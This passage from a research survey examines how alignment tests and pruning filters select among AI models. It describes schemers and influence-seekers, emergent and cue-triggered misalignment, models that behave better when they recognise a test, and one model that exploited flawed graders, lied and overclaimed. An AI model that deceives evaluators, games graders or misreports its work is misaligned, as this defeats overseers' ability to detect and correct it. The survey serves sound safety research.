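All three behave well enough to survive, so which one develops depends on other factors, such as how simple a motive is for a network to learn. A schemer must also reason that behaving well now serves a later goal. If this reasoning never changes what the model does in training, it may disappear and leave a fitness-seeker. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all, and notes that suitable training can help aligned motives score nearly as well.

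Some fitness-seekers are easier to catch than others. In an "honest test", developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own training in an isolated environment. A reward-seeker cares only about its reward on the current task, so if it believes the offer, it should accept even if the developers will discard the model afterwards. An influence-seeker wants to stay in use, so it should decline.

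Suppose a pool contains 10 aligned models, 80 reward-seekers and 10 influence-seekers, and an honest test catches 90% of the reward-seekers and nothing else. The 28 survivors are 10 aligned models, 8 reward-seekers and 10 influence-seekers, so the aligned and influence-seeking shares have both risen from 10% to 36%. More tests of this kind could remove the remaining reward-seekers but would leave as many influence-seekers as aligned models. This is still an improvement in a fixed pool. Continued training is more dangerous because it can turn a reward-seeker into something harder to detect. Redwood Research expects competition to push developers to keep training a visibly misaligned model, because such a model is hard to use and starting again takes time.

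The filter's motives also matter when it is a copy of the model under test. A reward-seeking filter would probably report a misbehaving copy, since it gains nothing by hiding the misbehaviour. An influence-seeking filter might not, because the report could lead the developer to withdraw both models.

The motives described above are idealised, and real models probably have mixed ones. The argument shows that models with different motives can pass the same test, but not how common each motive is. The decline in reward hacking under AIDE² also suggests that selection does not always make behaviour worse.

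### Eicher's simulation of repeated testing

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) modelled what happens when alignment tests determine which models have descendants. Each simulated model holds a fixed number of beliefs. Every belief has an alignment signal, which is how good it looks in a test, and a true value, which is how good its effects are. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative.

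In the basic version, each test question activates a few beliefs at random, and a model's score F is the average signal of the activated beliefs. The next generation consists of exact copies of the current models, drawn with probability proportional to e^(βF), where β sets the strength of selection.

Signals and values follow normal distributions centred on zero, with correlation r between them. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

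1/4 − arcsin(r)/(2π).

If signal and value are unrelated, a quarter of the beliefs are deceptive. The share falls to about 17% when their correlation is 0.5, 10% when it is 0.8 and zero when it is 1.

With r = 0, repeated selection raised the deceptive share from 0.25 to an average of 0.347. The test selected for beliefs with a positive signal, regardless of whether they were harmful. Half of the beliefs with a positive signal were harmful, so the beneficial half should have spread just as much. The average true value accordingly stayed close to zero, at −0.028. With r = 1, no deceptive beliefs remained.

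Eicher's most alarming figures come from a version with three clusters of beliefs. One is beneficial and looks good, one is nearly neutral, and one is harmful but looks as good as the beneficial one. The final deceptive share was 0.318 when 10% of beliefs came from the harmful cluster, and 0.553 when half did.

The rise from 0.1 to 0.318 overstates the effect of selection because the first figure includes only beliefs drawn from the harmful cluster, while the second includes every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, whichever cluster it came from. Beliefs in the neutral cluster have an average value of only 0.1, so many of them are probably deceptive from the start. The rise from 0.25 to 0.347 in the basic version is a cleaner comparison.

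Eicher then let the copies mutate by swapping some of their beliefs for random new ones. Under the strongest selection, mutation raised the final score from 0.698 to 0.962. The true value did not rise with the score. With mutation, it was −0.058 under the weakest selection and −0.083 under the strongest, though a developer who watched only the scores would have seen steady progress.

Improving the test's ability to detect harmful beliefs lowered the deceptive share by 0.044 but also lowered the models' scores. Replacing questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help on its own, and the average true value fell by 0.060. Combining both measures with mutation lowered the deceptive share by 0.087 and raised the true value by 0.122, while scores stayed about the same. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear which combination was responsible.

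The simulation is about abstract beliefs, not trained models. Its beliefs act independently, none of its models can reason about the test, and the value of r is assumed. It does not estimate how much deception real screening would produce.

### Stopping before misalignment appears

Several experiments with real models study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In the usual example, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may then give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

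In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, with secure code as a control. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what they would do after a betrayal, and another language model scored the completions for alignment. A model counted as emergently misaligned if its insecure version scored significantly worse than its secure one. GPT-4o met this criterion, but only two of the open models met it with both random seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters.

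For each affected run, the researchers looked for the last checkpoint before the difference became significant. The table shows how much of the task the model had learned by that checkpoint. The task was writing insecure code, which stands in for whatever a developer wants a model to learn.

| Affected run | Task learned | Last safe step (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 93% | 8 |
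| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 100% | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 75% | 12 |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 97% | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second seed | 87% | 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second seed | 100% | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second seed | 98.5% | 36 |

In five of the seven cases, early stopping avoided emergent misalignment while keeping at least 90% of task performance, and the average kept across all seven was 93%. But the last safe step varied from 8 to 36, and for Qwen3-235B it was twice as late with one seed as with the other. No single stopping point suits every run, so a developer would have to test the checkpoints of each one.

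The same results show that early pruning can miss misalignment that develops later in training. DeepSeek-V3.1 still looked aligned at step 8 and then deteriorated sharply. A filter that tested it only at step 8 would have approved a run that was badly misaligned by step 40, so a model that trains further after a test needs to be tested again.

The safe checkpoints may also be less safe than they look. A difference can be real without being statistically significant, and Schreiber and Goldstein chose and judged the checkpoints on the same benchmark, so some may have scored well by chance. Other tests sometimes gave different results. The DeepSeek base model in the table seemed aligned until step 36, but its performance on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, had begun to decline by step 3. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version when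 given adversarial prompts.

Early stopping worked less well when the training data were closer to what the benchmark measured. All 12 models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice became misaligned, as measured by the main benchmark. Early stopping could not prevent this in any of them while keeping 90% of task performance.

### Misalignment that needs a trigger

A model can also pass because the test lacks the cue that triggers its bad behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied models whose training combined insecure code with measures meant to prevent emergent misalignment. The models were asked eight open-ended questions in the usual form, then again with a cue that resembled the training data. The table gives the share of misaligned answers. In most rows, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. In the teaching row,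 it was a note that the answer was for a class.

| Model | Training | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o | 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code that users requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |
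| GPT-4o | Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | near 0% | 0.41% |

Mixing harmless examples into the bad training data almost eliminated the misalignment measured by the standard test, even when they made up only a tenth of the data. A developer using that test to choose between a clean dataset and one with 20% insecure code would have seen hardly any difference.

The cue can be just a topic. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make money quickly, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned the maritime industry.

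Further training on good examples reduces misalignment but doesn't eliminate it. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that insecure code had made misaligned and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. Misaligned answers on their standard test fell to 0.1%. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 chat examples and still found a rate of 0.41% with the coding cue, about ten times the rate without it. At 0.41%, a test with 100 answers would show no misalignment about two-thirds of the time, even if every question included the cue.

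Inoculation prompting, which some developers use on their most advanced models, had a similar weakness. It adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, so that the model is less likely to carry it over to other situations. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code under an instruction to be malicious behaved well without that instruction, but became misaligned again under some harmless instructions, such as one to be as truth-seeking as possible. In a separate experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, the training instruction later produced 11.6% misaligned answers if the model had written its own training answers, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them. Harmless variants of the instruction produced none in the model trained on its own answers.

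These models had learned to behave differently in different contexts, and the standard questions covered only some of those contexts, so the models could pass a test without recognising it or wanting to pass. The preventive measures still usually made bad behaviour rarer overall. But to catch what remains, a developer has to know which training data might have caused it and write test questions that resemble that data.

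### Warning signs inside the model

Looking inside a model may reveal problems that its answers don't. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which people can interpret. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice or insecure code, and looked for features that had become more active.

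One feature's activity perfectly separated the aligned from the misaligned models in the researchers' main set. In ordinary text, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Artificially strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

The feature was also more active in a model that had been trained to cheat on coding tasks and scored 0% on the main misalignment test. This warning was probably correct, because other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. A filter that used only the main test would have kept the model.

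The feature also gave an early warning when the researchers mixed bad examples into good training data. Its activity rose substantially once 5% of the examples were bad, while the behavioural test still found 0% misaligned answers. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

This was a fairly easy case because the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, had questions that reliably produced it, and compared models before and after a short period of training. They had also chosen the feature partly for its effect on the test, so its success with known cases is weak evidence that it would detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. If developers discarded every model in which the feature was active, any misaligned models that remained would be ones whose misalignment worked in some other way.

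### Models that suspect a test

A misaligned model that recognises it is being tested may behave well only during the test. Monitoring the model in use might still catch it, but several of the properties that monitoring depends on seem to be weakening, according to pre-release tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model then rated how much awareness of being tested had shaped what Mythos did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that this awareness influenced a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, and objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether it made the behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

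Screening could become much less effective if misaligned models behave better when they recognise the test. Suppose that, in the original example, they recognise it half the time and always pass when they do. Their pass rate rises from 10% to 55%, the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1.6, and the share of survivors that are aligned falls from 50% to 15%. Recognising the test has no effect on these figures if the models behave as they otherwise would.

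A small experiment found that telling a model it is being tested can greatly affect how often it cheats. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, placed two of Anthropic's Claude models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The table gives the share of attempts in which each model took a shortcut.

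| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated less with or without the line, but the line increased its advantage from 23 points to 46. A developer who compared the two models only in a clearly labelled test would therefore have overestimated the improvement.

The same post compared Fable 5.2 with Opus 5.5 on a wider set of such traps. Fable cheated in about 10% of attempts and Opus in about 30%. But on an ordinary programming task whose grading had exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 exploited them, and peralice judged that it lied, overclaimed and took advantage of weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. The work took only a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. If the pattern holds, a filter based on those traps would favour Fable 5.2 largely because it avoids recognisable traps.

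## Measuring what the filter discarded

If a filter passes a bad model, developers may find out once people start using it. They get no such evidence when the filter rejects a good model, so if they see thousands of accepted models perform poorly, they may tighten a filter that is already too strict.

### The selective-labels problem

Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). In the standard example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant will miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant, so the records contain no outcomes for defendants kept in jail.

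*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a company that wanted to compare a model with its human loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but there was no repayment record to check when an officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved.

Pruning records have the same gap. They can show what a stricter filter would have lost, but not what a more lenient one would have gained. Suppose a new filter would have kept 100 runs that the old one stopped. None, some or all of them could have finished well, and the records cannot narrow the range. Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solve this problem by taking the cases a lenient judge released and checking how a stricter rule would have done on them. A developer can do something similar by pruning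 one search very mildly and testing stricter filters on its records.

Researchers often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to cases it under-represents. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such methods often fail here, even if the records include everything that influenced the decisions. If the filter uses a fixed cut-off, no candidate below it has a finished run that could be given more weight. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only by assuming, among other things, that every kind of case has some chance of a recorded outcome. Without such assumptions, it can give only a range.

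*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from a lender that approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these loans, 66% defaulted, compared with 39% of those approved in the usual way. Selection cannot explain the whole gap, because even if every rejected applicant in the records had defaulted, the overall rate would have been only 58%. In a simulation, the loans a credit model approved appeared to have a 1.4% default rate when the model was tested only on previously approved applicants, but the real rate was 21%.

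### Why a useful score looks weak among survivors

Survivors' records can also make a filter look worse than it is, because the narrow range of their scores lowers the correlation with the final result. If r is the correlation in the whole pool, and u is the standard deviation of the survivors' scores divided by that of the whole pool, the correlation among survivors is

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

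In the normal model, keeping the top quarter gives a u of 0.49. A correlation of 0.6 in the whole pool therefore falls to 0.35 among the survivors.

A developer who saw only the 0.35 might conclude that the early score is a poor guide and stop using it. The psychologist Cyril Burt called this mistake a "time-honoured fallacy", as Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017) note in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*.

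The developer might also switch to a worse score. Suppose a second score has a correlation of 0.5 with the final result, and its errors are independent of the first score's. Among runs selected on the first score, this correlation falls only to 0.44. The second score then looks better than the first, although it is worse for filtering the whole pool.

Thorndike (1947) reports a similar effect in *Problems and Techniques*, using pilot tests from the Second World War. The US Army Air Forces admitted 1,036 men to pilot training regardless of their test scores. Among all of them, the combined score correlated 0.64 with success in training, and a test of instrument comprehension correlated 0.45. Among the 136 men who would have qualified under the strict standards used late in the war, the correlations were 0.18 and 0.27, so the single test appeared to predict success better than the combined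 score. The range-restriction formula predicts about 0.34 for the combined score after a cut this severe. The further drop to 0.18 may be due to chance or to a separate exam that the qualified men had also passed.

Selecting on the sum of two scores can also make them look negatively correlated when they are not. In a simulation by Zimmermann and colleagues, a university admitted the top 20% of applicants by the sum of an entrance test and school grades. The two were unrelated among applicants but had a correlation of −0.71 among those admitted, because anyone with low grades needed a high test score to get in. A developer who selects networks on accuracy plus speed could likewise find that the more accurate survivors are slower, and infer a trade-off that does not exist in the full pool.

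The formula also works in reverse. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the usual correction, which in the same notation is

r = (r′/u) / √(1 + r′²(1/u² − 1)).

The correction turns a correlation of 0.35 back into 0.6, but only if the relationship is a straight line and final results vary around that line by the same amount at every early score. Slow starters could break the second condition, since runs with low early scores may include both hopeless ones and some of the best. Data from the surviving runs can't show whether this happens. *Predictive validities* (2009) warns against trusting corrections while such assumptions are untested, and recommends collecting outcomes for a complete group of applicants instead.

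### Retraining on survivors

Developers can retrain a filter as new runs finish, but the new data include only runs the filter kept. If the filter overrates one kind of run, many of those runs continue and finish badly, and the retrained filter rates that kind lower. But if it underrates a kind, it stops those runs early, so no new results can raise that kind's rating.

Suppose that, in past records, 20% of runs with a high learning rate finished well, compared with 25% of those with a low one. A new training method then raises the true figures to 40% for high-rate runs and 30% for low-rate runs, but the filter continues only the low-rate runs. After retraining on 1,000 of them, it estimates their success rate at about 30%, while its estimate for high-rate runs stays at 20%. The estimated gap in favor of low-rate runs has therefore widened, even though high-rate runs now do better.

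Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) proved in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* that a filter trained only on the cases it accepted can remain too strict permanently. Their proof assumes that the cut-off starts out too strict and that the learning method changes its rule only after making errors on its training data. If the rule makes no errors on the accepted cases, the filter will never accept a kind of case it used to reject.

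Methods that extrapolate beyond the accepted cases can sometimes overcome the selection effect. Kilbertus and colleagues simulated a bank that needed 70% of its loans repaid and set its first cut-off on a credit score ranging from 300 to 820. The bank then fitted a model to the repayments and used it for later decisions. Those decisions could be close to the best possible if the first cut-off was lenient, but they were essentially useless if it was 650 or higher, however much data the bank collected.

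The remedy is to give every kind of candidate some chance of continuing, either by choosing at random or by accepting every nth case. In the learning-rate example, continuing 100 high-rate runs would produce about 40 good ones, enough to show that the old 20% figure was wrong.

### False optima in evolutionary search

When each candidate in an evolutionary search takes a lot of time or computation to test, researchers often replace many of the tests with predictions from a surrogate, a model fitted to earlier results.

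The search may then settle on a false optimum, which *Surrogate-Assisted Genetic Algorithm for Wrapper Feature Selection* (2021) defines as a point that is best under the surrogate but not under the real test. Suppose the surrogate was fitted to results from networks with one to four layers, where each extra layer added two points of accuracy. If it extrapolates that trend, it will rate 20-layer networks 32 points above four-layer ones, and the search will fill the population with them. If accuracy peaks at six layers, the population will get worse while its predicted scores rise. Training a single 20-layer network would reveal the error.

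According to *Evolutionary Approaches to Expensive Optimisation* (2013), a search can do without real tests only if the surrogate is very accurate. There are two common ways to schedule real tests. Individual-based control, which *Benchmarking Surrogate-Assisted Genetic Recommender Systems* (2019) describes, uses the real test on some candidates in every generation and the surrogate on the rest. Generation-based control uses either the real test or the surrogate on a whole generation.

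*A Surrogate-Assisted Controller for Expensive Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a generation-based version of its controller that randomly chooses whether to run all the policies in a generation or score them with a learned value function. When it uses the value function, it also keeps the best policy it has recorded in the population, so a bad prediction cannot remove that policy.

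Running real tests only on the candidates that the surrogate rates highest exposes false optima quickly, but it provides no evidence about candidates that the surrogate wrongly rates low. To find those, the developer has to test some low-rated candidates too. Retraining a reward model on the latest outputs has the same weakness, since raters see few answers of the kinds that earlier filtering made rare.

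### Auditing a random sample

To estimate false rejections in a live search, a developer can continue some of the rejected runs anyway. Suppose a search starts 1,250 runs and, after a tenth of their training, keeps 250 and rejects 1,000. An audit could work like this:

1. Decide in advance what counts as a good final result, such as 90% accuracy.
2. Pick 50 of the rejected runs at random, and record each run's chance of being picked, here 5%.
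3. Train them to the end in the same way as the survivors.
4. Record their final accuracy, along with traits that the filter did not score, such as robustness.
5. Weight each run by one divided by its chance of being picked. Here, each run stands for 1/0.05 = 20 rejected runs.
6. Add up the weights of the good runs to estimate the number of false rejections.

If three of the 50 sampled runs reach 90%, an estimated 60 of the rejected runs, or 6%, were false rejections. If 90 survivors also reached 90%, the pool contained about 150 good runs, and the filter rejected 40% of them. The 95% interval is wide, from about 14 to 160 false rejections, or 13% to 64% of the good runs.

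An audit is even less informative when the best runs are rare. If none of the 50 audited runs does well, as many as 56 of the 1,000 rejected runs could still be good (the upper 95% limit). If five of the rejected runs would have been outstanding, the audit has a 77% chance of missing all five. It has a 5% chance of including the best rejected run, so it usually cannot measure the best-survivor gap. Repeating the audit in 20 similar searches would provide 1,000 finished runs and a much better estimate, as long as the filter and the training methods stayed much the same.

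The developer could instead sample more heavily near the cut-off, where false rejections are probably more common. Suppose 30 of the audited runs come from the 200 nearest the cut-off and 20 from the other 800. Each audited run then represents about 6.7 runs if it is from near the cut-off and 40 if it is from further away. Three good runs from near the cut-off and one from further away again give an estimate of 60, but the one from further away contributes two-thirds of it. Kilbertus and colleagues likewise warn that estimates become unstable when some cases had only a small chance of acceptance.

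Common traits are easier to measure than rare successes. If half of the rejected runs have some trait, a sample of 50 will usually estimate that share to within 14 percentage points. So if 80% of the survivors have the trait, one audit of that size will probably show that the filter favours it or something related to it.

Many recent pruning studies do not need an audit because, like Städeli and colleagues, they simulate the filter on finished runs. Claret and colleagues came closer to a live audit by resuming stopped runs of their network-evolving system. Their rule had stopped about 10% of the successful runs in the test set, but only about half of the runs in that set were stopped runs. If the rule stopped three-quarters of the runs in an ordinary search, each stopped run in the test would have to count three times as much as a passing one. The rule would then lose about 24% of successful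 runs, assuming the tested runs were typical.

### Auditing or postponing the decision

In the 1,250-run example, the first tenth of training uses as much computing as 125 full runs, and finishing the surviving runs uses as much as another 225. Auditing 50 rejected runs adds the equivalent of 45, which raises the total by 13%. This kind of information costs lenders more, since two-thirds of the randomly approved loans in Kozodoi and colleagues' data went bad, whereas a failed training run wastes only computing.

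A developer could also postpone the uncertain decisions. Training the 200 rejected runs nearest the cut-off for another tenth of the schedule would take as much computing as 20 full runs, plus the computing needed to finish any that then qualify. Doing this for all 1,000 would take as much as 100 full runs. *Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training* recommends staged stopping for a similar reason, because stopping poor runs early frees computing to compare the promising ones more accurately.

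Delaying the filter is especially useful when the first scores contain almost no information. In Claret and colleagues' system, 93% of the test runs were at chance level in generation 0, but only 29% stayed there through all 17 generations. A filter applied at the start could not have separated most of the runs that later improved from those that never did.

Postponing borderline decisions helps the current search more directly than an audit does, and in this example it takes less compute. But it saves only the runs that improve before the next cut, and it provides no information about the 800 runs that the filter rejected with high confidence. An audit covers those runs too, and its results can improve the filter for later searches.

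Pruning lightly at first is another way to learn about a new filter. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) analyses how to balance losses while learning against later gains. In its simplest case, which ignores differences between individuals, the best policy starts with a lenient threshold and tightens it as outcomes accumulate. Developers who often change their training methods would still need to audit a few rejected runs after tightening the filter, because a kind of run that used to fail may start to succeed.
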